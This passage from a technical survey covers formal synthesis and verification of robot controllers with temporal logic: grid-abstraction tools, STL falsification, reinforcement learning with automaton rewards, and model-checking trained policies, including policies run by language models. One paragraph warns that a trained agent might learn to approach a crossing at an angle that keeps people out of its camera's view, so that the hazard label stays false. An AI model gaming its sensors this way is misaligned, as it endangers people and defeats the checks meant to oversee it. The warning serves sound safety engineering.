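Whatever the disturbance does, the robot then passes through a sequence of cells that the environment could have chosen in the game. The strategy wins against every such sequence, so the robot satisfies the formula. Alternating simulation, an older relation, also allows the robot's command to differ from the one in the abstract game, but the controller then has to translate between them. Under either relation, the abstraction has to allow for sensor errors, because if the robot's position estimate can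 be wrong by 10 centimetres, the robot may look up the wrong cell.

An answer of "unrealizable" is less reliable. With cells 1 metre long, a robot that starts between 3 and 4 metres and moves right ends up between 3.8 and 5.2 metres. It may still be in the same cell, so the abstraction lists the cell as its own successor. In the game, the environment can choose that successor forever, so no controller can guarantee the patrol and the solver returns "unrealizable". The real robot advances at least 0.8 metres per step, so it would leave the cell within two steps. Cells of 0.8 metres or less avoid this problem.

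Even the finer grid is pessimistic. From the left end of the corridor, the robot reaches b within 10 moves, but the game guarantees only one new cell per move, so its bound is 16 moves. A requirement to reach b within 12 moves would fail on this grid even though the robot could meet it.

Motion between steps needs separate treatment because the formula is checked only at each step. Suppose a crossing occupies the metre between 4.5 and 5.5. The robot can be at 4.4 at one step and 5.6 at the next, so it drives through the crossing without being in it at either step. A controller could then satisfy G(h → ¬c) and still hit someone. To prevent this, the engineer can widen the crossing in the model to more than 1.2 metres, the longest possible move, or use a tool that computes a region containing the whole path of each move.

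### The number of cells

With 100 cells per dimension, a model with three variables has a million cells, and one with six has a trillion. The memory figures below again assume 16 bytes per state.

| Variables | Example | Cells | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Position on a floor | 10,000 | 160 kB |
| 3 | Position and heading | 1 million | 16 MB |
| 4 | Position, heading and speed | 100 million | 1.6 GB |
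| 6 | Two robots, each with position and heading | 10¹² | 16 TB |
| 12 | A quadrotor with position, orientation and their rates | 10²⁴ | 16 trillion TB |

The number of possible successors also grows with the number of variables. If a command can lead to three cells in each dimension, as in the corridor, it has 27 possible successors with three variables and 729 with six. Refining a six-dimensional grid by halving the cell length multiplies the number of cells by 64.

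A more powerful computer helps only a little. In six dimensions, a computer with a thousand times as much memory could store about three times as many cells along each dimension.

### Tools for grid abstraction

SCOTS, ROCS and TuLiP treat disturbances as an opponent with limited strength, as in the corridor example. StocHy, AMYTISS and IMPaCT treat them as random noise and compute probabilities. The six tools accept very different parts of LTL:

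| Tool | Disturbance | Requirements it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SCOTS | Bounded | Safety and reachability; users can program other games |
| ROCS | Bounded | Safety, reachability, reach and stay; version 2 adds LTL formulas that have a deterministic Büchi automaton |
| TuLiP | Bounded | GR(1) |
| StocHy | Random | Safety and reachability |
| AMYTISS | Random | Safety, reachability, and reaching a target while avoiding a region, all within a fixed number of steps |
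| IMPaCT | Random | The same three, with or without a time limit |

ROCS and TuLiP are therefore the natural choices for the patrol GF a ∧ GF b. The three tools also form their cells differently. SCOTS uses a uniform grid, while ROCS starts with large cells and splits them only where necessary. TuLiP works with linear or piecewise linear dynamics and divides the space into polytopes, shapes with flat sides, according to whether the robot can drive from one to another.

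The three stochastic tools cannot accept the patrol. AMYTISS includes a script that exports its finite model to PRISM, which can check full LTL on an MDP. However, the guarantee for the original robot covers only a limited number of steps, so PRISM's answer for an endless patrol would be exact for the MDP but not guaranteed to hold for the robot. For tasks that end, *IMPaCT* (Wooding and Lavaei, 2024) mentions SySCoRe, a MATLAB toolbox that accepts co-safe formulas.

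### Errors in the stochastic abstractions

Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so it could move the robot from any cell to any other in one step, and an opponent choosing the noise could always win. The tools instead compute the probability of landing in each cell.

AMYTISS computes these probabilities from one representative point per cell, so they may differ slightly from those at the robot's actual position. The error in the final probability is at most the product of the number of steps, the cell size, the volume of the state space, and a constant for how sharply the transition probabilities change with position. If the product of the last three is 0.001, the bound is 0.008 after 8 steps and reaches 1, which makes it useless, after 1,000 steps.

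IMPaCT computes the lowest and highest probability over all positions in the cell, which gives an interval MDP. The bounds remain valid however long the robot runs, and IMPaCT solves the model with interval iteration to avoid stopping too early. The bounds can still be uninformative. According to Wooding and Lavaei, endless safety requirements often produce a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, or 0 for both. The second result also occurs for the endless patrol with slipping wheels.

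Computing a controller also takes longer without a time limit. On a four-variable model of a building's heating with 1,225 states, IMPaCT computed a controller for ten steps in under five seconds, but needed more than six hours without a limit, using the same solver.

### Reported sizes

Cauchi, Degiorgio and Abate (2019), in *StocHy*, report results for models with up to 12 continuous dimensions, and the other two tools reach even higher numbers. The size of the grid puts these figures in perspective:

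| Tool and problem | Dimensions | Cells per dimension | States | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StocHy, benchmark | 12 | 2 | 4,096 | 3.1 h | 4 GB |
| AMYTISS, road traffic | 5 | 28 | 17.2 million | 4.4 s | 8.8 GB |
| AMYTISS, parking a car | 7 | 5 or 6 on average | 157,500 | 14 min | 10.2 GB |
| IMPaCT, vehicle | 3 | 21, 21 and 35 | 15,435 | 2.6 h | over 90 GB |
| IMPaCT, building | 7 | 21 in two, 3 in five | 107,163 | not finished in 24 h | over 90 GB |
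| IMPaCT, benchmark | 14 | 2 | 16,384 | 29 min | over 2 GB |

With two cells per dimension, the abstraction records only which half of its range each variable is in, which is too coarse for steering a robot. In *AMYTISS*, Lavaei, Khaled and colleagues (2020) advise readers to look at the number of state–input pairs instead of the dimension. Their two-dimensional robot example has about 50 times as many pairs as the 12-dimensional benchmark.

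The times were measured on very different machines. AMYTISS used a data-centre graphics processor for both results in the table. On a 72-core server without a graphics processor, it took 21.5 hours to solve the car-parking problem. IMPaCT ran on a computer with 128 processor cores and 2 terabytes of memory. On comparable laptops, AMYTISS was 375 times faster than StocHy on the 12-dimensional benchmark.

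AMYTISS can also save memory by recomputing probabilities whenever it needs them. For the parking problem, this reduced memory from 10.2 gigabytes to 31 megabytes and increased the time on the graphics processor from 14 to 21 minutes. IMPaCT needs much more memory per state because it stores two large tables, one for the lowest and one for the highest probabilities.

All three tools work in discrete time, so they all have the problem of motion between steps. Lavaei and colleagues, and Wooding and Lavaei, both use a robot that must reach a target while avoiding a square obstacle 4 units wide. Apart from noise, one of the available commands moves the robot 6 units in a single step, so the robot can jump over the obstacle, and the tools count this as avoiding it. The probabilities are correct for the equations, but a real robot following the same controller could drive into the obstacle.

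### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds real numbers and deadlines to the temporal operators. For example, G over [0, 20] of (speed < 120) means the speed stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds. An STL formula for the corridor patrol could require that, at every moment in the first ten minutes, the robot visits b within the next minute. An 11-minute recording is long enough to check this requirement, but no finite recording is long enough to check GF b.

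STL also measures how well a run satisfies a formula. This measure is called robustness. For the speed limit, it is the smallest value of 120 minus the speed during the 20 seconds. A run that peaks at 112 has a robustness of 8, and one that peaks at 123 has a robustness of −3. Software can therefore search for better or worse runs by raising or lowering the robustness, without building an automaton or a grid.

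A common way to plan with STL is to encode the robot's dynamics and the formula over a fixed number of steps as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Yin and colleagues call the method sound and complete, meaning that any plan it returns satisfies the formula in the model and that the solver can find a plan of that length if one exists. The method avoids dividing the state space into cells, whose number would multiply with each added state variable, but its solving time can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

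The plan is a fixed list of commands for one starting state and a model without disturbances, so it doesn't cover a person entering the crossing or a wheel slipping. Replanning at every step lets the robot react, but Yin and colleagues warn that the robot may then reach a state from which no acceptable plan remains. A controller built from a grid abstraction cannot lead the robot into such a state, because it is computed to handle every disturbance in its model.

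The other main use is falsification, which searches for a run that violates the requirement. A tool simulates the system, computes the robustness and adjusts the inputs to lower it. If the robustness falls below zero, the tool has found a violation. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition between eight such tools. The organizers replay each reported input to confirm that it violates the requirement.

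Falsification needs only a simulator, so it can handle models far too large for a grid. One benchmark is an F-16 aircraft with 16 continuous variables that must not hit the ground within 15 seconds. A grid with ten cells per dimension would have 10¹⁶ cells, but the falsification tools search only over three starting angles. ARIsTEO, one of these tools, is designed for models whose simulation can take hours. It searches a faster approximate model, then checks any violation on the original.

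The result also depends on how well the search is guided. Another competitor, ATheNA, used a scoring function that its developers wrote by hand for each requirement after studying each model. For two of the gear-shifting requirements, it used only this function, without the robustness. A team that knows less about its system might miss a violation that ATheNA would find.

| Method | If it finds something | If it finds nothing |
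|---|---|---|
| Grid synthesis with bounded disturbances | The controller satisfies the formula on every run of the model, at the sampled steps | A finer grid might still yield a controller |
| STL optimization | One planned run satisfies the formula | No plan of that length exists in the model, if the solver finished |
| STL falsification | The model violates the requirement | The requirement may still be false |

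Falsification is often worth trying first, since a violation found in a few minutes can save a day of computing an abstraction. It also works when nobody has written equations for the controller, as long as the simulator can run it.

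## Training an agent on an LTL objective

Reinforcement learning, like falsification, needs only a simulator. An agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. This suits an MDP with unknown probabilities, such as a model of a robot whose slip rate nobody has measured. The engineer has to turn the LTL formula into rewards, and a reward that looks natural can favor a policy that violates the formula.

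### Rewarding accepting transitions

The usual method translates the formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and runs it alongside the environment. After each step, a labelling function determines which propositions are true, the automaton moves, and the agent receives a reward if the automaton took an accepting transition. The policy takes the environment's state and the automaton's state as input. Software doesn't have to build the product of the environment and the automaton, because it only updates the automaton's current state, as *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) explains. Each jump to the automaton's deterministic part becomes an extra action that changes the automaton's state without moving the robot.

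For the crossing, the automaton can alternate between "next b" and "next a". Reaching the required end takes an accepting transition to the other state. A step in which h and c are both true leads to a third state, from which no further reward is possible. On the satisfying run from the first section, the agent receives these rewards:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
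| h (person in crossing) | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Robot's cell after its move | c | b | b | c | a | a |
| Automaton state after the step | next b | next a | next a | next a | next b | next b |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As in the earlier models, the automaton state is the robot's memory. At steps 1 and 4, the robot is in c when a person arrives, but it has to move to b the first time and to a the second.

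Without this memory, a policy could choose a direction at random whenever the robot is in c. If the wheels never slip, the robot would still patrol both ends with probability 1, but half the times it entered the crossing, it would return to the end it came from. Random choices do not help with some other tasks, such as F b ∧ FG a, which requires the robot to visit b and eventually stay in a for good. A robot that starts in a and chooses its moves using only its current cell and h will either never leave a or, with probability 1, keep leaving it forever. It therefore succeeds with probability 0, while a policy that records whether the robot has visited b succeeds with probability 1.

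### How a discount can select the wrong policy

Most learning algorithms maximize a discounted return, in which a reward received after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ, for some discount factor γ below 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite, but it also favors early rewards over later, more reliable ones.

Suppose the building has a detour around the crossing that always takes 20 steps and on which the robot never meets a person. At the crossing, as in the earlier example with slipping wheels, the waiting controller needs about 2.5 steps per trip and has a clash with probability 0.022. The robot satisfies the patrol requirement with probability 1 if it always takes the detour and, as before, with probability 0 if it always uses the crossing.

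| Return | Always the detour | Always the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 per arrival, γ = 0.99 | 4.5 | 20.9 |
| Reward 1 per arrival, γ = 0.999 | 49.5 | 40.4 |
| Two discount factors, γ = 0.9999 and β = 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| Two discount factors, γ = 0.999999 and β = 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Probability of satisfaction | 1 | 0 |

With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the agent learns the policy that is certain to fail. The detour has the higher expected discounted return only when γ exceeds about 0.9987, or about 0.9999 if the detour takes 200 steps. The engineer can't calculate this threshold in advance because it depends on the slip rate, which the agent has to learn.

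The rows with two discount factors use a reward scheme described in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025). An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − β and discounts future rewards by β, while every other state gives no reward and discounts by γ. If γ approaches 1 and 1 − γ shrinks faster than 1 − β, the expected return of any policy approaches its probability of satisfying the formula. Long gaps between visits to accepting states then barely reduce the return, and the agent gets close to the maximum return of 1 only by visiting accepting states repeatedly.

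*Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) proves that, for a given product MDP, there exist a discount factor and a limit on the rewards for which the reward-maximizing policy is exactly optimal for the formula. Finding these values in advance would require knowledge of the MDP. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) restates the result under an explicit assumption and describes guarantees for continuous states and actions as an open problem.

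Another scheme, eventual discounting, discounts only at accepting visits and ignores the steps between them. It ranks the detour above the crossing for every γ, because the length of the detour no longer matters. Jackermeier and Abate show that the learned policy's probability of success falls short of the best by at most 2 log(1/γ) times the largest expected number of accepting visits that a policy can make on runs that fail. This bound is useless in this building, because a robot that takes the detour almost every time and the crossing very rarely can make arbitrarily many accepting visits before its first clash.

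Eventual discounting also does not reward speed. For F b, a robot that reaches b in ten steps gets the same return as one that takes ten thousand. Jackermeier and Abate therefore discount every step in their own experiments and accept that the resulting policy may be less likely to satisfy the formula.

### Mungojerrie, LCRL and reward machines

Mungojerrie is the best of the three for testing a reward scheme because it can also calculate the right answer. Its learner trains on a finite model written in the PRISM language, without access to the model's probabilities. Mungojerrie then builds the Markov chain induced by the learned policy and model-checks it. LCRL (logically constrained reinforcement learning) and the reward-machine libraries work with ordinary Python environments, so they suit a robot simulator better.

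| | Mungojerrie | LCRL | Reward-machine libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Finite PRISM model, with one or two players | Python, finite or continuous | Python, finite or continuous |
| Task | Automaton in HOA format, or LTL through a translator | Limit-deterministic Büchi automaton | Reward machine, often for LTLf or co-safe LTL |
| Learner | Q-learning, double Q-learning, Sarsa(λ) | Q-learning, or neural networks for continuous states | Q-learning or neural networks |
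| Guarantee | Optimal policy in the limit for most reward schemes, plus a model check | Optimal policy in the limit on finite models | Highest discounted reward in the limit on finite models |
| Software | C++, version 1.0 in 2021 | Python research code | Python research code |

The original reward-machine code depends on OpenAI's Gym and Baselines libraries, which OpenAI no longer develops. All of these are research tools, so it is worth checking that the current version of one builds before planning a project around it.

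Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021) list the reward schemes in Mungojerrie and warn that one of them, from a 2014 paper, can produce suboptimal policies. Version 1.0 of the tool rejects automata with several acceptance marks, such as Spot's one-state automaton for the patrol, so the user has to request an ordinary Büchi or parity automaton.

The choice between equivalent automata can affect learning. Hahn and colleagues tested two automata for FG x ∨ GF y on a model with two long chains of states. In one chain, the agent sees x for a long time and then only y. In the other, the order is reversed. With the first automaton, the agent tends to commit early to "x forever". After 2,000 training episodes, it had usually learned a policy that succeeded with probability 0.5, while with the second automaton it reliably learned one that succeeded with probability 1.

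A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads the same labels as an automaton and outputs a reward on each transition. A machine for the delivery task could output a reward of 1 when the robot returns to a after fetching something from b. Because the machine is known, the library can use one real move to train the policy in every machine state. For example, when the robot moves from c to b on its way to b, the library can also compute the reward for the same move if the robot had been heading for a.

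Reward machines can also handle signal temporal logic (STL) if they include clocks. The robustness of an STL formula depends on the whole run so far, whereas standard learning algorithms expect a reward that depends only on the current state. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, add the state of a timed automaton and its clock values to the agent's input, so that the reward depends only on this extended state and the run need not be stored. In their simulations, agents trained this way satisfied long-horizon formulas more often than agents that received the robustness as their reward.

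### Why finite experience gives no guarantee

All these guarantees hold in the limit of unlimited training. An engineer would prefer a guarantee that, after a stated number of steps, the policy is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. A learning algorithm with such a guarantee is called probably approximately correct (PAC) if the number of steps is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula has a PAC algorithm for all MDPs only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps always settles whether it is true.

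The proof uses two environments that look the same until a rare event occurs. In both, a robot faces a closed door with two buttons. Each press of one button opens the door with probability p, and each press of the other jams it permanently with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The left button opens the door in the first environment, and the right button does in the second. The requirement is F open.

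1. In either building, a robot that always presses the correct button succeeds with probability 1. One that alternates between them succeeds only about half the time.
2. As long as no press has had any effect, the two buildings have produced the same data. Whatever policy the algorithm then chooses, it has at least an even chance of being far from optimal in one of the buildings.
3. The probability that N presses all have no effect is (1 − p)ᴺ.
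4. The algorithm therefore fails in one of the buildings with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2. Keeping this below δ requires N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

As p approaches 0, this minimum grows without limit. The robot doesn't know p, so no number of presses is enough for every building.

| p | Chance that 100,000 presses have no effect | Presses needed for δ = 0.1, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | practically 0 | 1,609 |
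| 10⁻⁵ | 0.37 | 161,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.90 | 1.6 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.9999 | 1.6 billion |

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to any formula that is not finitary. They look for a behavior that satisfies the formula if it repeats forever, but that a later departure could always turn into a violation, or for one that violates the formula if it repeats forever, but that a later departure could always turn into a satisfying run. They then label the waiting, open and jammed states so that a run satisfies the formula exactly when the door opens. For the safety requirement G ¬c, for example, they put the label c on the jammed state.

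F b, G(h → ¬c) and GF a are therefore unlearnable in this sense. Ending the task when the robot reaches b does not help, because that may take arbitrarily long. "Reach b within 20 steps" is finitary and has a PAC algorithm. Discounted rewards also have one, because events in the distant future barely affect the return. With γ = 0.99, ignoring a fault that occurs once in a million steps changes the return by at most about a ten-thousandth of its maximum. The same fault can reduce the probability of an endless patrol from 1 to 0.

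Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on the two-environment problem. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply. They reached the same conclusion from the other environment and formula they tested.

Extra knowledge about the environment can restore the guarantee. Yang and colleagues cite one algorithm that needs a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities and another that needs the time the system takes to reach a steady state. An engineer might be able to justify a lower bound for a simulator whose code lists its random events. For a real building, it would be hard to defend the claim that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001. A third algorithm reports the best accuracy it can prove in the time available, but this can be ε = 1, which every policy satisfies.

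Other researchers change the objective or the type of guarantee. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) studies a logic whose operators discount the future, and gives a PAC algorithm for it. The best policy in this logic may need more memory as the discount factor rises, and can need infinite memory if the formula uses several discount factors. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) translates LTL into an average reward per step, then solves a series of discounted problems with increasing discount factors and accuracy. This method converges to an optimal policy for the original formula, but there is no way to tell after any finite time how close it is.

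### Agents that follow unseen formulas

An agent trained on a single automaton must be retrained from scratch if the formula changes. Since 2021, several research groups have each trained a single policy to follow formulas that were absent from its training.

DeepLTL, by Jackermeier and Abate, trains a policy on short sequences of goals, each with things to avoid, such as "reach blue while avoiding green, then reach yellow". When given a formula, it builds an automaton from the formula and searches for paths into an accepting cycle, each of which gives a sequence of goals. A neural network trained along with the policy estimates which sequence is most likely to succeed, and the policy follows that sequence until the automaton changes state.

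Many of the experiments use ZoneEnv, a simulated floor with randomly placed colored zones that a robot senses by lidar. After 15 million training steps, DeepLTL satisfied six complex finite tasks in 90% to 98% of episodes. The rate was 85% to 89% for GCRL-LTL, which chains together policies for single goals, and 14% to 93% for LTL2Action, which feeds the formula's syntax tree to a neural network.

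In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) argue that DeepLTL performs worse on longer sequences because they differ from its training examples. Their system, GenZ-LTL, gives the policy only the current goal, so a task with 12 goals looks no different from a task with one. It also treats the things to avoid as hard constraints during training, instead of just subtracting a penalty. If a goal takes too long, GenZ-LTL tries another path through the automaton. When no path remains, it reports failure, but the formula may still be possible to satisfy.

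An agent that sees only its current goal can make a later one impossible to reach. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) modified ZoneEnv so that all the green zones disappear when the robot first enters a purple one. Their system, StructLTL, describes each goal with a short Boolean formula and lets the policy take later goals into account. They also built a warehouse environment in which the robot carries crates and vases, so that many propositions can be true at once.

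| Success rate by task | StructLTL | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | LTL2Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four harder ZoneEnv tasks, average | not tested | 98% | 87% | 12% |
| Three ZoneEnv tasks that require looking ahead | 92–94% | 49–65% | 78–89% | 28–35% |
| Ten warehouse tasks | 80–99% | 6–99% | 52–99% | 6–98% |
| Six warehouse tasks with unseen combinations | 77–97% | 45–77% | 4–78% | not tested |

Guo and colleagues ran the test in the first row and Jackermeier and colleagues ran the others, so each group was testing its own system, which was also the newest in the comparison. In the warehouse, GenZ-LTL ran without one of its main components, which simplifies the robot's observations, because that component does not apply there. In the last row, the agents trained on combinations of at most two propositions and were tested on combinations of three, such as being in region A while carrying both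 a crate and a vase.

StructLTL does worse than other systems on some tasks. It scored 80% on the warehouse task, the lowest of the three newer systems, and GenZ-LTL with all its components usually finished ZoneEnv tasks in fewer steps than StructLTL did.

The rate of violations matters more for endless tasks. Guo and colleagues ran three such tasks in ZoneEnv for ten times the length of a training episode. GenZ-LTL broke the safety rule in 3% to 7% of runs, compared with 13% to 39% for DeepLTL. This is a large improvement, but at 7% per run, a robot would have only about an even chance of completing ten such runs without a violation.

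### Gradients from a differentiable simulator

An ordinary learning algorithm improves the policy by trial and error. A differentiable simulator also computes how a small change in each action would change the robot's later positions and speeds. This information is useless if the reward jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a region, because the reward's slope is zero everywhere else.

Bozkurt, Belta and Lin therefore replace true-or-false labels with probabilities. The probability assigned to "the torso is above 5 centimetres", for example, rises smoothly near the threshold. The automaton state becomes a list of probabilities, one for each state, and the reward is (1 − β) times the total probability of the accepting states. This makes the whole calculation differentiable, so the learning algorithm can follow its gradient.

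They tested this on a cart with a pole and on three simulated walking robots, Hopper, Cheetah and Ant. Each walking robot had to keep its torso above a critical height, repeatedly return to a safer height, reach a given speed and then stop. Even this simple formula produces an automaton with four states and 16 transitions from each, of which only four earn a reward.

| Environment | State dimensions | Learning with gradients | PPO and SAC, without gradients |
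|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 5 | Return above 0.8 within 20 million steps | SAC and one of five PPO runs learned nothing useful in 100 million |
| Hopper | 10 | Return above 0.8 within 20 million steps | PPO needed 100 million; one SAC run got stuck |
| Cheetah | 17 | Return above 0.9 | PPO suboptimal after 100 million; SAC stuck |
| Ant | 37 | Near-optimal policy, learned quickly | Suboptimal |

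Two further tests suggest that soft labels caused the improvement. The gradient-based algorithms did much worse with ordinary rewards, mostly worse than PPO and SAC. With simpler formulas, all the algorithms eventually learned a nearly optimal policy.

Soft labels can inflate the returns in the table, which are not measured rates of satisfaction. Suppose a robot stands just outside b forever and the soft label gives it a 1% probability of being inside. With γ = 0.9999 and β = 0.99, the small rewards add up to a return of 0.50, although the run never satisfies GF b. Bozkurt and colleagues note that the probabilities must be exactly 0 or 1 beyond some threshold, and rely on numerical rounding to ensure this. Counting how many test runs satisfy the formula with ordinary labels would be safer.

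The method also needs a simulator that can compute these slopes through contacts between the robot and the ground. Many simulators can't do this, and neither can the real robot.

### Sparse rewards, large automata and camera images

Without gradients, an agent has to find its first reward by chance. A robot that wanders at random along a corridor of 100 cells takes about 10,000 steps to reach the far end, and until then it has no way to tell good actions from bad ones. DeepLTL and StructLTL start with single goals and move on to harder sequences as the policy improves. Extra rewards for partial progress can also speed up learning, but poorly chosen ones change which policy is best.

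The number of possible labels can be a greater problem than the number of automaton states. Ten propositions give 1,024 possible labels, and a goal may require or forbid any of them. Guo and colleagues calculate that directly encoding one goal and the combinations to avoid takes |AP| + 2^|AP| bits, where |AP| is the number of propositions, or 1,034 bits for ten propositions. GenZ-LTL avoids this encoding in ZoneEnv by merging the lidar readings into two sets, one for the zone to reach and one for all the zones to avoid, which works because the robot senses every color in the same way. StructLTL's Boolean formulas are more general, since "a and not c" covers every combination of the other propositions.

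A policy that handles each goal well can still fail on long sequences. If each goal succeeds with probability 0.98, independently of the others, a sequence of 12 succeeds with probability 0.78. Jackermeier and colleagues trained StructLTL on sequences of at most two goals and tested it on sequences of up to 12. It did better than the other systems, but its success rate still fell as the sequences grew longer.

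All three systems assume a labelling function that is always correct. A simulator can provide one because it stores the position of every object. A real robot may have to detect people and places with a neural network that classifies camera images, and the automaton processes wrong labels as if they were correct. Suppose the network wrongly reports "at b" in one frame out of 1,000, and a trip takes two minutes at ten frames per second. If the errors are independent, about 70% of trips will include at least one false report. The automaton then switches to "next a", and the robot turns back before it has reached b. Requiring several positive frames in a row removes most isolated errors, but not persistent ones, such as those caused by a poster that looks like the loading bay.

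Missed detections are worse, because the reward doesn't penalize them. If the network doesn't detect the person in the crossing, h is false and the agent gets no penalty for driving in. Training can make such misses more common, because an agent that gets more reward when h is false may learn to approach the crossing at an angle that keeps people out of its camera's view. The labels used for rewards should therefore come from a separate source, such as a ceiling camera or the simulator's record of where people are. Exploration on the real robot also needs safeguards from the first step, because the agent learns about clashes by having them.

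## Verifying a trained policy

Once training stops, the policy is a fixed function, and an engineer can check it without relying on how it was trained. The method depends on how the environment is modeled. If the model is finite, a program can compute the policy's action in every reachable state and then the probability that a property holds. If the model is a set of differential equations, a program can compute a region that contains every possible run over the next few seconds. If only a simulator is available, the engineer can run the policy many times and put a statistical bound on its failure rate.

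### Building the induced Markov chain

COOL-MC is an open-source tool that connects trained policies to the model checker Storm. The user supplies an MDP in the PRISM language, a policy and a property. As Gross explains in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), the tool then builds the induced Markov chain one state at a time:

1. It starts in the initial state.
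2. It converts the state into the policy's input and asks the policy for an action.
3. It looks up where the PRISM model allows that action to lead, and adds those states and their probabilities to the chain.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every new state, but doesn't explore beyond states where the property is already decided.
5. It passes the finished chain to Storm, which computes the probability of the property.

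COOL-MC uses only the network's outputs, so the network's size affects only how long each query takes. If the network picks an action that the model does not allow, COOL-MC substitutes the first allowed action in alphabetical order. The result therefore applies to the network together with this rule, and the deployed robot has to follow the same rule for the result to apply to it.

Suppose a network controls the crossing robot, its wheels never slip, and a person is in the crossing with probability 0.2 at each step. The network's input is the robot's cell, the end it must visit next, and h. Training has left one fault: once the robot reaches b, the network always tells it to stay. Starting from a, the tool finds six reachable states, with the robot in a, in c on the way to b, or in b, and h either true or false in each case. Each state describes the moment after the robot sees h and before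 it moves. The rule about the crossing therefore becomes G(h → X ¬c): if a person is there, the robot must not be in c after its move. The chain gives these probabilities:

| Property | Probability |
|---|---|
| F b | 1 |
| G(h → X ¬c) | 1 |
| GF a ∧ GF b | 0 |

The first two results look perfect, and only the last reveals the fault.

### PCTL properties and full LTL

COOL-MC's published studies use PCTL, mostly with a single "eventually" or "until", so they contain no query like the one in the last row. On a finite Markov chain, PCTL can express the patrol indirectly:

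`P=? [ F P>=1 [ G (P>=1 [ F "a" ] & P>=1 [ F "b" ]) ] ]`

This is the probability of reaching a part of the chain from which the robot is certain to keep returning to both ends. This method does not give the best probability for an MDP, because in an MDP each inner `P>=1` must hold under every policy.

Full LTL would make such tricks unnecessary and give a single probability for requirements that mix order, recurrence and safety. Storm can already check LTL formulas on Markov chains, so the extension looks modest. The tool would have to build the whole chain, because a finite path may not determine whether an LTL formula holds, and Storm would then form the product of the chain and a deterministic automaton. The largest chain below has 27,856 states, so a four-state automaton would give at most 111,424 product states. A policy trained on an LTL objective usually takes the automaton state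 as an input, so the engineer has to add that state to the PRISM model before building the chain.

### How much smaller the chain is

Fixing a policy leaves only one action in each state and may make many states unreachable. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) measured both effects on a model of three bridges that share a maintenance budget. In each of 20 years, the policy chooses one of up to 63 combinations of repairs.

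| | Full MDP | Induced chain |
|---|---|---|
| States | 156,579 | 27,856 |
| Transitions | 50.9 million | 227,468 |

The chain has about a sixth of the full MDP's states but less than a two-hundredth of its transitions. COOL-MC built and checked the chain in 51 seconds and found that a bridge fails with probability 0.0355 under the trained policy. The best possible policy has a failure probability of 0. Storm computed that optimum from the full MDP, so this model was still small enough to check without fixing a policy. The deterioration rates are invented, so the 0.0355 figure does not apply to any real bridge.

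The size of the chain depends on the property. To compute the probability that some bridge falls into poor condition, the tool can stop exploring as soon as one does. That chain has only 5,174 states and took 6.5 seconds.

The saving was smaller in the sepsis study, which uses a treatment model derived from about 17,000 patient records. The trained policy could still reach all 717 states, but the number of transitions fell from 112,821 to 35,045. The policy's survival probability was 0.8751, the highest any policy can achieve in the model.

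Rebuilding the chain with altered inputs can reveal how a policy reaches its result. When Gross made the bridge policy treat every year as one of the last four, the failure probability rose from 0.0355 to 0.0754. This suggests that the policy had learned to neglect maintenance near the end of the simulation, when later failures no longer count. The sepsis policy relied mainly on the previous dose of fluids, even though its survival probability was optimal. In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) checked a taxi policy on a chain with 206 relevant states and found that it completes two jobs with probability 1. Without the inputs for the passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs, the probability fell to 0.25, about what the taxi would achieve by guessing among four destinations.

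### Policies run by language models

The same procedure works if a language model chooses the actions. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) turned each state into a prompt and the model's answer into an action. They tested five small open models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters where stated, on three simple tasks.

In one task, an agent crosses a slippery four-by-four grid with holes. Four of the five language models fell into a hole with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a network trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral, fell in with probability 0, but its chain had only four states. The goal is six moves from the start, so every route to it passes through at least seven positions. Mistral's agent was safe because it never got near the goal, and a second query for the probability of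 reaching the goal would have shown this.

Almost all the time went into waiting for the models' answers. Llama 3.2 took 678 seconds for 691 states of a stock-trading task, or about a second per state. A small DeepSeek model that reasons before answering took over four hours for 17 states of the grid, or about 15 minutes per state, and did not finish the trading task within five hours.

Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same answer. The result applies only to that language model with that prompt, parser and seed, so rewording the prompt would require a new check. Deployed language models usually sample their answers. The chain could include this randomness if the tool had the probability of each action, but the software that ran the models did not provide these probabilities.

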